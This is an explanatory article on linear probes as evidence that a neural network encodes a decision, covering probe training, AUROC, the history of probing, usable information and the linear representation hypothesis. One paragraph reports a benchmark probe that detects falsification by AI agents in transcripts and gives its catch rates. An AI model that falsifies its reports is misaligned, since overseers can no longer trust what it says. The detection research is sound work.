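# Linear probes as evidence that a neural network explicitly encodes a decision

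## What is a linear probe and what does it measure?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal state of a neural network while the network stays unchanged. The probe takes the numbers the network computes partway through processing an input, forms a weighted sum of them and compares the sum with a threshold. The result is a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a language model is about to refuse a request. Probing is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how networks arrive at their outputs.

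Many recent probes predict the network's own behaviour. Some language models can call tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, using numbers from inside the model before it had written any of its reasoning. The probes did well, and the researchers concluded that such models can encode a choice of action before they begin to reason in text. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what a probe score measures.

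### From a prompt to activations

A language model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second component, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of interpretability research, describe the layers as adding to a running total. In simplified form:

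vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The model uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute a score for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A probe's input is an activation, also called a hidden state, which is the vector at a given layer and token position. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a researcher has to choose among them. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because, in these models, the vector at any position can't depend on later tokens, so only the vector at the last position can depend on the whole prompt.

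The layers' computations depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Freezing the model means keeping these weights fixed while the probe learns. If training the probe also changed the weights, it would push the network towards making the label easier to predict, and the probe's score would describe the altered network instead of the original.

### Training and testing a probe

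Esakkiraja and colleagues first gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from When2Call, a benchmark whose test set has 3,652 multiple-choice examples. Each example pairs a user's request with a list of available tools, which may be empty. The models wrote out their reasoning and then either called a tool or did not.

The researchers then recorded activations at roughly every fourth layer and at nine token positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the token that follows the reasoning. They could do this by running the model once over the finished text. Later tokens don't affect activations at earlier positions, so the vector at an early position is the same as it was when the model had generated the text only up to that point.

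Each stored vector then needs a label for the probe to predict. Here the label was 1 if the model called a tool and 0 if it did not. When2Call also has an answer key for what a model ought to do, but training on those labels would produce a different probe. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position, so each prompt contributed exactly one vector to each probe.

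The last step is to test the probe on prompts it was not trained on. A probe on Llama 3 8B has 4,096 weights, and with only a few hundred training prompts it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its score on those prompts is almost uninformative. Esakkiraja and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part.

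Held-out examples also have to differ in content from the training examples. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probed four models for whether a medical answer was correct. They used 500 exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and put 80% of the questions in the training set. They kept both answers to each question on the same side of the split. Otherwise, training on a question's right answer could have helped the probe classify the wrong one during testing.

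### Two ways to choose the weights

The usual probe is logistic regression. For an activation x it computes

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, w·x is the sum of each weight times its matching number, and b is a constant offset. The function σ converts the result to a number p between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability. The probe predicts "tool" when p is at least 0.5, or equivalently when w·x + b is at least zero. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the actual label). Most researchers add a penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation, to make the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, first rescaled every coordinate of the activations to mean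 zero and variance one, then used a penalty of strength λ = 10.

The other common probe needs no training in that sense. Take the average activation for each class and subtract:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the mean over the positive examples and μ₋ the mean over the negative ones. The score of a new activation is again w·x. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed this difference-of-means probe for language models under the name "mass-mean probing". Mishra and colleagues, who used it as a check on their logistic probe, put the threshold halfway between the two class means after projecting them onto w.

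A toy case makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a model has activations of only two numbers, and a researcher has stored six of them.

| Prompt | Activation | What the model did | Score, 3x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | called a tool | 15 |
| B | (5, 1) | called a tool | 16 |
| C | (6, 2) | called a tool | 20 |
| D | (1, 2) | no tool | 5 |
| E | (2, 0) | no tool | 6 |
| F | (3, 1) | no tool | 10 |

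The three tool-call activations average (5, 2) and the other three average (2, 1). The difference is w = (3, 1), which gives the scores in the last column. The two averages score 17 and 7, so we set the threshold halfway between them, at 12. All the tool calls score above 12 and the rest score below it, so the two classes are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary (here a straight line) divides them without error. A seventh prompt with activation (3, 4) scores 3×3 + 4 = 13, just over the threshold, so the probe predicts a tool call. Its activation is slightly closer to (5, 2) than to (2, 1).

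Logistic regression would give a different direction. Marks and Tegmark point out that on separable data it converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. For these six points, that boundary has direction (2, 1) and threshold 9. It also classifies all six correctly and gives the same result as the first probe for (3, 4). But an activation at (4, 0.5) scores 12.5 on the first probe, which classifies it as a tool call, and 8.5 on the second, which classifies it as no tool call.

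Which direction is better depends on the purpose. The difference of means uses only the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression fits every point. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can therefore separate the classes better when their means are a poor guide. But Marks and Tegmark warn that if the activations also vary with an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression tilts its boundary to cancel the interference, and its weights no longer point along the feature that the researcher wanted to find. Good classification therefore does not identify a unique direction in the network.

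### Accuracy and AUROC

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as accuracy, AUROC, or both. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

They can differ widely. Suppose we apply the probe with direction (3, 1) and threshold 12 to eight new prompts, written in a different style from the training prompts. The four prompts on which the model calls a tool score 21, 19, 18 and 15, and the four on which it doesn't call one score 16, 14, 13 and 10. Seven of the eight scores exceed 12, so the probe predicts seven tool calls. It is right about five of the eight prompts, an accuracy of 62.5%, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

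The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the tool-call prompt scores higher than the other prompt. Pairing each of the four tool-call prompts with each of the four others makes sixteen pairs. The tool-call prompts with scores of 21, 19 and 18 score higher than all four of the others. The one with a score of 15 is higher than 14, 13 and 10 but lower than 16. The tool-call prompt therefore scores higher in fifteen of the sixteen pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. The probe ranks the prompts nearly perfectly, but its threshold is in the wrong place. Moving the threshold to 14.5 would raise accuracy to seven out of eight without changing the AUROC.

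An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that some threshold classifies every tested example correctly. The AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect it. *PredictaBoard* (2025) warns that a classifier with badly miscalibrated probabilities can therefore still have a high AUROC. A probe also can't get a high AUROC by always predicting the more common class. If a model calls a tool on 90 out of 100 prompts, a probe that always predicts a tool call has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

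The same gap appears in real results. Mishra and colleagues probed four models and found a mean AUROC of 0.775 on textbook-style statements. Mean accuracy was 70.3% with the cutoff at p = 0.5 and 73.3% with the best cutoff for each model. When they changed the writing style, for example to clinical shorthand, the best cutoff for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. Logistic regression and difference of means ranked the statements about equally well, with mean AUROCs of 0.721 and 0.724 over all models and styles.

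A larger discrepancy appears in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which replayed the transcripts. When the threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns raised a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

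Someone who wants to use a probe as an alarm needs to know how it performs at a fixed threshold. AUROC is usually more informative about what the activations contain, because it measures how well the probe's direction ranks positive examples above negative ones, regardless of the threshold. However, if all the scores shift together when the prompt style changes, each style can have an excellent AUROC even though no single threshold works for both.

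### Where the method comes from

This use of the word "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image classifier and trained it to predict the image's category, without letting that training affect the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the same body. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they studied, the probe error fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured.

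Probe accuracy can improve from one layer to the next even though no layer can hold more information about the image than the one before it, since each layer only transforms what the previous layer passes on. Alain and Bengio explained this by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump has at least as much information, but only the picture is useful to somebody who needs to run away. A linear probe's accuracy likewise depends on how easy the information is to use. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) later explained more precisely that the amount of information a linear probe recovers can rise from one layer to the next even as the true amount falls, because what remains has become easier to separate with a flat boundary.

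Alain and Bengio also tested their probes on a small, untrained digit-recognition network. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, an early sign that a probe's score means little without a baseline.

Slightly earlier, language researchers had begun training classifiers to predict grammatical properties from word vectors. Belinkov (2021) surveys the probing literature critically in *Probing Classifiers*. In his formal description, a probe's score depends on the probe and its training examples, as well as on the original model and that model's training data. Researchers had taken good scores as evidence of the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms. In his account, the main limitation is that the probe is trained without reference to the model's own task, so a correlation between activations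 and a property doesn't establish whether the model relies on that property.

Barez and colleagues count probes among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. They recommend probes for establishing that information is present, comparing layers and suggesting hypotheses. But they do not consider probing alone to be mechanistic interpretability, because it does not test what the computation depends on.

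### From a score to a claim about a decision

Arguments that a good probe score shows a decision inside the network usually rely on four claims, though few papers state them separately.

1. *The probe predicts the decision.* This is the measurement itself: on prompts it has not met before, the classifier anticipates what the model will do.

2. *So the activations carry information about the decision.* If the score is reliably above chance, this much is hard to deny. It is also a modest claim. The activations come from the prompt, and a prompt that asks for tomorrow's weather carries information about a coming tool call before any network has processed it.

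3. *So the information is in an accessible form.* One weighted sum was enough to recover it, and many researchers call such information explicit. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes linear probes as a test of whether information is "explicitly represented in hidden states", whether or not the model uses it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), an AUC of 1.000 is enough for the statement that the model's internal state "already encodes the distinction".

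4. *So the network has the decision and acts on it.* Here the subject changes from what an outside classifier can extract to what the later layers do. An activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream ever reads, and a probe would pick them up just the same. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not rest this claim on their probes alone. They added the difference-of-means vector to the activations while the model was running, and checked whether it then called a tool where it otherwise would not have.

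## Why is linear readability taken as explicit encoding?

When researchers call a decision "explicitly encoded" because a linear probe can predict it, they mean that the activations hold it in a form that takes very little work to read. The claim is about the information's format and can hardly be about its mere presence, because everything needed to work out the decision was there before the first layer ran.

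### Processing adds no information

Suppose a model always picks the next token with the highest score. Its decision is then a fixed function of the prompt, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough patience could compute it by hand. Let P be the prompt, H the activations at some layer and D the decision. Since the network computes H from P and nothing else, information theory gives

I(H; D) ≤ I(P; D)

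Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The rule is called the data processing inequality, and Alain and Bengio took it as the starting point for their probes.

The inequality applies to the whole prompt and to all of a layer's vectors taken together, but not to the vector at a single position. Before the first layer, the vector for the last token depends only on that token, which may be a colon or a line break. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, so this vector can contain more information about the prompt in later layers. A probe at the last position can therefore improve from layer to layer because information has arrived from earlier in the prompt, as well as because the information has become easier for the probe to read.

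### Four points that no line can divide

To see what a change of format can do, suppose someone asks a model either "Is it true that …?" or "Is it false that …?" about a statement. Let x₁ be 1 if the question asks about falsity and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true. A well-informed model answers "no" when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, a function known as exclusive or (XOR).

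| Question | Statement | x₁ | x₂ | Answer | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | true | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Is it true? | false | 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| Is it false? | true | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 1 |
| Is it false? | false | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 |

No linear probe on x₁ and x₂ classifies all four rows correctly. Such a probe would need a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that is positive for "no" and negative for "yes". The two "no" rows require w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two "yes" rows require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These two sums contradict each other. The difference-of-means probe also fails, because both classes have the average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference is zero and the probe has no direction.

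If the network also computes a third number, the product x₁x₂, a linear probe with weights (1, 1, −2) and a threshold of 0.5 classifies every row correctly, as the last column shows. The product adds no information, since it depends only on the other two numbers. One unit of an MLP can compute it, because max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 in the other three cases.

In the two-number format, the network represents what the question asks and whether the statement is false, but it has not yet combined them to determine the answer. The best argument for treating linear readability as evidence about a decision is that a probe for the answer that fails at one layer and succeeds at a later one can show where the network combined the two.

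### Untangling in the visual system

Neuroscientists had already made the same argument about the brain. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, asked why it is hard to recognise a face when the eye receives all the information. They pictured each glimpse as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, or about a million axes for the cells that carry signals out of the retina. As a face turns, moves or changes size, its point travels over a curved surface. The surfaces for two faces don't cross, but they lie together like two crumpled sheets of paper, so no flat boundary can separate them. The information is present, but DiCarlo and Cox called it "badly formatted". On this account, the visual system flattens and separates the surfaces stage by stage.

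The main evidence came from monkeys. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, even when the object's position and size varied. Nonlinear classifiers did not do much better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population of neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. If the classifier had been doing the difficult part of the computation, it should have succeeded on V1 too.

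DiCarlo and Cox acknowledged that one could equally describe recognition as a single, very complicated decision function applied to the retinal image, and that the difference is largely one of terminology. They preferred to describe it as re-representation followed by a simple readout, partly because a single neuron can plausibly carry out that readout. The neuron does the same arithmetic as a linear probe when it adds up its inputs, each weighted by the strength of a synapse, and fires if the total passes a threshold.

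In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) defined an explicit representation as one whose content biological neurons can decode in a single step. They pointed out that neuroscientists who apply the term to linearly decodable information often make a "tacit assumption that downstream neurons actually do use the information". In their view, calling a pattern of activity a representation already implies such use, which researchers can test by manipulating the activity and observing behaviour. A decoder shows only that a neuron with access to the whole population *could* extract the information.

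In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) distinguished the information that a brain region contains from the information that is explicit in it, and gave linear readout as only one example of what "explicit" might mean. They drew ten hypothetical arrangements of items from two categories. In some, a straight line separates the categories, while another requires a quadratic curve. In yet another, most items are distinct from one another, but no simple boundary separates the categories.

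### How quick does access have to be?

Philosophers of mind had disputed what "explicit" means. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that written words are a poor guide. A word on a page has a definite place and meaning, keeps that meaning when moved, and is immediately available to anyone who knows the language. Representations in a brain may lack most of these properties. Kirsh therefore emphasized availability: "Explicitness really concerns how quickly information can be accessed" (quoted in Steiner 2005, *Mental Explicitness*). One of his conditions for explicitness is that the system can read the symbol in constant time, meaning that the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

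Kirsh later illustrated the idea with arithmetic. "The fifth root of 3125" and "5" denote the same number, but a reader has to calculate it from the first expression unless they have memorised the powers of 5. So explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the reader as well as the representation.

Robert Hadley replied in 1995 that the constant-time criterion is far too strict. He argued that it would exclude virtually every sentence of natural language, because long sentences take longer to understand than short ones. Yet most people think of a plain written sentence as a typical explicit statement. Hadley also denied that the ordinary distinction was as confused as Kirsh had claimed, and offered definitions closer to everyday usage.

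Steiner objected for a different reason, arguing that quick access is a fact about the system's abilities and doesn't tell us whether the information is currently active or merely stored. For example, a language model's weights store the fact that Paris is the capital of France even while the model is answering a question about cooking. Steiner's own definition requires a distinct physical structure that occurs at the time and whose function is to carry the content. Probes meet part of this requirement because they read activations from a particular run, but they can't show that a pattern of activation has the function of carrying the decision.

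The constant-time criterion is too lenient for transformers. Llama 3 8B sends every prompt through 32 layers. A longer prompt requires more arithmetic because attention compares more positions, but the comparisons run in parallel and the number of layers stays the same. Anything the model can compute from the raw prompt before it writes its first token therefore takes a constant number of sequential steps. By this standard, the answer to the XOR question is already explicit in the prompt, so "explicit" no longer distinguishes one layer from another.

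The criterion still separates what a model can compute in one forward pass from what it has to reason out in writing, where the number of steps grows with the text. To compare layers, however, we have to count the steps, not just check whether their number is constant. Information that can be read out with one weighted sum is more explicit than information that takes ten layers to extract, and a linear probe tests for the most explicit kind, which needs only that sum.

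### Information relative to a reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied the mathematics for this dependence on the reader. They begin with a family V of permitted predictors. A predictor f takes an input x, or a blank input ∅, and returns a probability for each possible label y. The uncertainty that remains for readers in V is the lowest average log loss that any of them can achieve:

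H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

Here E is the average over examples, and "inf" is the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference that seeing the input makes:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it counts only what those predictors can extract.

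In the XOR example, suppose the four rows are equally common and V is the set of all logistic regressions. With no input, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Given x₁ and x₂, the best logistic regression still outputs 0.5 every time, so the uncertainty stays at one bit and the usable information is zero. When the product is available, logistic regression can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its weights, so the usable information is one bit. For a reader who may use any function, the usable information is one bit in both formats.

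A trained probe estimates how much information about the decision can be read linearly from the model's activations. If a model calls a tool on half of the prompts, guessing without seeing the activations has an average loss of one bit per prompt. A logistic probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits on held-out prompts has therefore recovered about 0.7 bits of information per prompt.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. If the public key is known, the ciphertext and the plain text have the same mutual information with any label, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a family of ordinary language-processing functions can use almost none of the information in the ciphertext, so decryption creates usable information. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it more cautiously, saying that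 the inequality still holds for ordinary information and only usability has increased. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information but little that a restricted reader can use.

The definition works for any choice of V, so it doesn't justify making V linear. One reason to use linear readers is statistical. Xu and colleagues bounded the error in estimating V-information from a finite sample. The bound is tighter for simpler families, and for linear predictors with limited weights it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. That is a good reason for a researcher with 500 prompts to use a linear probe, but it has nothing to do with how the network works. Linear readability can be connected with explicit encoding *for the network*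 only if V resembles the network's own readers.

### How transformer components read an activation

In a transformer the resemblance is close. Leaving out a rescaling step that comes before each component, and writing x_i for the activation at position i, the main operations are:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| How strongly position i attends to position j | (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) |
| What attention copies from position j | W_O W_V x_j |
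| MLP | W_out φ(W_in x_i), with φ a nonlinear function |
| Scores for the next token | W_U x_i, at the last layer |

Each W is a matrix whose entries were fixed in training. Every operation starts by multiplying an activation by one of these matrices. Each row produces one weighted sum of the activation's numbers, as a probe does before applying its threshold. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen assumed a neuron that receives input from the entire population. Few real neurons do, but each row of W_in has a weight for every number in the activation. If a decision lies along some direction, a later component needs only one suitable row to read it.

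At the output, a linear format is compulsory. Suppose the model is about to answer "yes" or "no". Each word's score is a row of W_U times the final activation x, so the logit margin, the difference between the two scores, is

(w_yes − w_no) · x

The model answers "yes" rather than "no" when the margin, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, is positive. The margin is a linear function of the final activation, so it gives a linear classifier that perfectly predicts the model's choice between the two words. A successful probe on the final activation just before the model answers is therefore expected, because the architecture guarantees that a perfect direction exists. Probes become informative at earlier layers, or when the decision is still many tokens away.

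Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offered a more general argument in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They proved that any feature the model decodes through a linear interface, such as W_U or W_O W_V, must occupy the same subspace in every context. If the interface outputs w · x, then two contexts that require the same output must have activations with the same projection onto w, and may differ only at right angles to it. But the theorem covers only "communicable" features, which are linearly decodable by definition, so it doesn't show that a given decision is linearly decodable.

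Their experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy. In runs where it found an irregular solution, a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing among 97 numbers. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well. So when the output layer could read a nonlinear format, training sometimes produced one. Much of the linear structure in ordinary language models may arise because their output layers can read only linear formats.

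Saurez and colleagues also tested whether a word's vector can serve as the direction for its concept. They took the vector for "France" from Llama 3 8B, did the same for four other countries, and used these directions without further training to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The best attention head classified 83% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. On sentences expressing six emotions, the best head reached 52%. Both figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because each comes from the most accurate of the model's many heads. Still, the directions classified the phrases far better than chance without being fitted to them, which would be surprising if linear structure were only an artefact of training probes.

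### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the term's popularity to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. They counted two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. If the hypothesis is right, a linear probe reads a decision in the form in which the network stores it.

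Park, Choe and Veitch gave the linear representation hypothesis its best-known formal treatment in 2024. Using pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", they distinguished three senses in which a concept might be linear: the differences between paired vectors all lie in one shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output (steering). They proved that the three senses are connected, given a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors.

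Why angles need a choice at all is clear from the model's output formula. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of a token y after a context x is

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's row of the output matrix. Multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, and all the products λ · γ stay the same. The model behaves exactly as before, yet the angles among its activations have changed. Park and colleagues' "causal inner product" fixes a convention under which the probing direction and the steering direction correspond.

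A relabelling of this kind can't make a separable decision inseparable, because a trained probe can learn different weights to compensate. It can change the score of a difference-of-means probe, because the class means determine that probe's direction. The linear representation hypothesis therefore depends on which relabellings matter, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

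Park and colleagues' proof applies only to the last layer, because their formula describes only that layer. Most probes of decisions operate on intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues warn that the proof does not justify claims about those layers.

The linear representation hypothesis doesn't justify treating a linearly readable decision as explicitly encoded. Its strong version holds that all the features a network uses are directions, but researchers have found exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is well supported but doesn't identify which ones. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for example, researchers found a linear representation for the relation between countries and capitals but none for the relation between companies and their chief executives, which appears less often in text. Lee and colleagues list dozens of papers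 that nevertheless assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods. This reasoning risks becoming circular if researchers use the hypothesis to justify a probe and then count the probe's success as support for the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues recommend that each claim specify the model, layer, feature definition and dataset, and be tested separately.

### Layers also compute nonlinear functions

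Taking a weighted sum is only a component's first step. An attention score multiplies a weighted sum from one position by a weighted sum from another, so it can compute a product such as x₁x₂ directly when the two numbers are at different positions. An MLP applies its nonlinear function φ to each weighted sum and then combines the results. In the XOR example, one such unit was enough to produce the missing product.

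"Decodable in a single step" is therefore ambiguous, because a step could be what one unit does or what one layer does. The two-number format of XOR is not explicit by the first definition, since a weighted sum with a threshold can't read it, but it is explicit by the second, since the next MLP can extract the answer. The architecture gives no reason to prefer the first definition. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that features that act through nonlinear gating, such as attention scores, may not have the stable directions that their theorem describes.

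Every component in the table above can read a linearly encoded decision with a row of weights, and the output layer can read only linear encodings. A nonlinear format suits only some components. Linearly encoded information is therefore accessible to the whole network. Information in another format may also be accessible, so a failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one.

Accessible here means accessible to *some* set of weights. A researcher chooses the probe's weights to predict a label, but the model's own weights were trained without regard to that label, so later components may ignore the direction that the probe finds. Philosophers call the inference from "we can decode it" to "the system represents it" the decoder's dictum. The argument from format does not support the further claim that the model uses the decoded information.

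### What researchers mean by "explicitly"

The more careful recent papers distinguish how a property is encoded from whether the model uses it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) infers from accuracy well above the baseline that a flat boundary separates the activations by that property at that layer, and adds that whether the model uses the direction "is a separate question". Its probes are also stricter than usual, because they compress each activation from 2,048 numbers to the 16 combinations that vary most across the training prompts before applying logistic regression. The readout is still linear, but it can find only what lies along those 16 combinations. In Xu and colleagues' terms, V is smaller, and a success shows that the property lies among the larger variations in the activations.

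*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* concludes that, in one task, Gemma-2-9B encodes the structure it needs but fails to use it when producing the answer. The model had to track nested brackets and close them correctly. A linear probe on its activations identified how many brackets were open at each step with 82.0% accuracy, but the model got 0.0% of the problems right when it wrote out its reasoning in full.

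If explicit means linearly readable, the first half of that conclusion is correct for the count of open brackets. But the count alone is not the solution, because closing the brackets also depends on which kinds are open and in what order, and a probe for depth tests neither. The count is also a fact about the text, not a decision of Gemma's, and the probe would have had to predict the same count whatever Gemma went on to answer.

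## Does the probe predict the model's decision or the right answer?

A probe could predict the number of open brackets in Gemma-2-9B's problems even though the model got every problem wrong, so the probe was clearly not predicting the model's decision. When a model's decisions match the correct answers on most prompts, the two are easier to confuse. Both may also correlate with some property of the input, such as the presence of a particular word. A probe with a high score may be predicting any of the three.

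### Cases that tell the targets apart

Suppose a model has to judge whether statements are true, and most of the false ones happen to contain the word "not". Here are four invented cases.

| | Statement | Contains "not" | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris is in France. | no | yes | yes |
| B | Rome is not in Italy. | yes | no | no |
| C | Madrid is not in Peru. | yes | yes | yes |
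| D | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | no | no | yes |

A probe that outputs "yes" for A and "no" for B could be tracking the wording, the model's decision or the correct answer, and more cases like these would not show which. In case C, a probe that has learned to detect "not" outputs "no", while a probe for the decision or the correct answer outputs "yes". In case D, the model is wrong, so a probe for the decision outputs "yes" and a probe for the correct answer outputs "no".

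Cases like D are rare when the model is good. If it answers 95% of yes-no questions correctly, a probe that tracks the correct answer perfectly also predicts the model's decision 95% of the time. In a test set of 200 prompts, only the ten that the model gets wrong can distinguish the two. On those ten, the decision is the opposite of the correct answer, so a probe that predicts the decision eight times predicts the correct answer twice. The probe's score on these prompts is worth reporting separately, because so few prompts have little effect on the overall score.

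Training a probe on the model's own decisions, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did with tool calls, is the right choice for a claim about decisions. But if those decisions match the correct answers on nearly every training prompt, training on either produces nearly the same probe. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) addressed this ambiguity in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In Bob's version of addition, a sum counts as true if its first digit is one too high.

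The probes were trained on Alice's prompts, where the model gives the correct answer, and tested on prompts where Bob's answer differs from Alice's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still predicted the correct answer even though the model gave the wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In later layers, some probes predicted the model's output instead. Probes trained on the same labels can therefore predict the correct answer at one layer and the model's decision at another.

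Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same activation, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the model's choice. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 90.9% of the time and the correct-answer probe agreed with the model's choice on 98.5% of questions, so that benchmark can hardly distinguish the two targets. The two targets differ more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The model scored 58.8% there, the correct-answer probe scored 80.1%, and they chose the same option on only 61.8% of questions. The probes for the model's own choice often exceeded 90% accuracy across the benchmarks, so both targets were linearly decodable from the same layer.

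Separating a decision from a property of the input requires the same kind of test. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, along with the usual cases. The activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful at the last token of the instruction, and by whether the model refused at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting tokens after the instruction. Moving a probe by a few tokens can therefore change what it tracks, and researchers would miss the change if they tested only on refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones.

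### The last layer guarantees a perfect probe

For a one-token answer, the logit margin is itself a perfect linear probe for a greedy choice between two words, as the model's output formula showed. With h for the final state after the last normalisation step and u for the difference between the two words' output vectors, the margin is

m = u · h

This holds whatever the model has learned, so a network with random weights has such a probe too.

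Probing just before the normalisation step doesn't avoid the problem. Llama and Qwen models normalise a vector x by dividing it by its root mean square r and multiplying each coordinate by a fixed gain gᵢ, so

m = (1/r) × Σ uᵢ gᵢ xᵢ

Since r is positive, dividing by it doesn't change the sign of m, so the weights uᵢgᵢ also give a perfect linear probe on the unnormalised state. With more than two options, the model picks the highest of several linear scores, as a multiclass linear classifier does.

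A trained probe can still score below 100%, because a few hundred prompts may not be enough to find u among thousands of possible weights. The guarantee also covers only the choice between the two words, and a model that writes freely can produce a third token whatever the sign of m. Within those limits, a high score for the decision is expected here and is informative only at earlier layers or positions.

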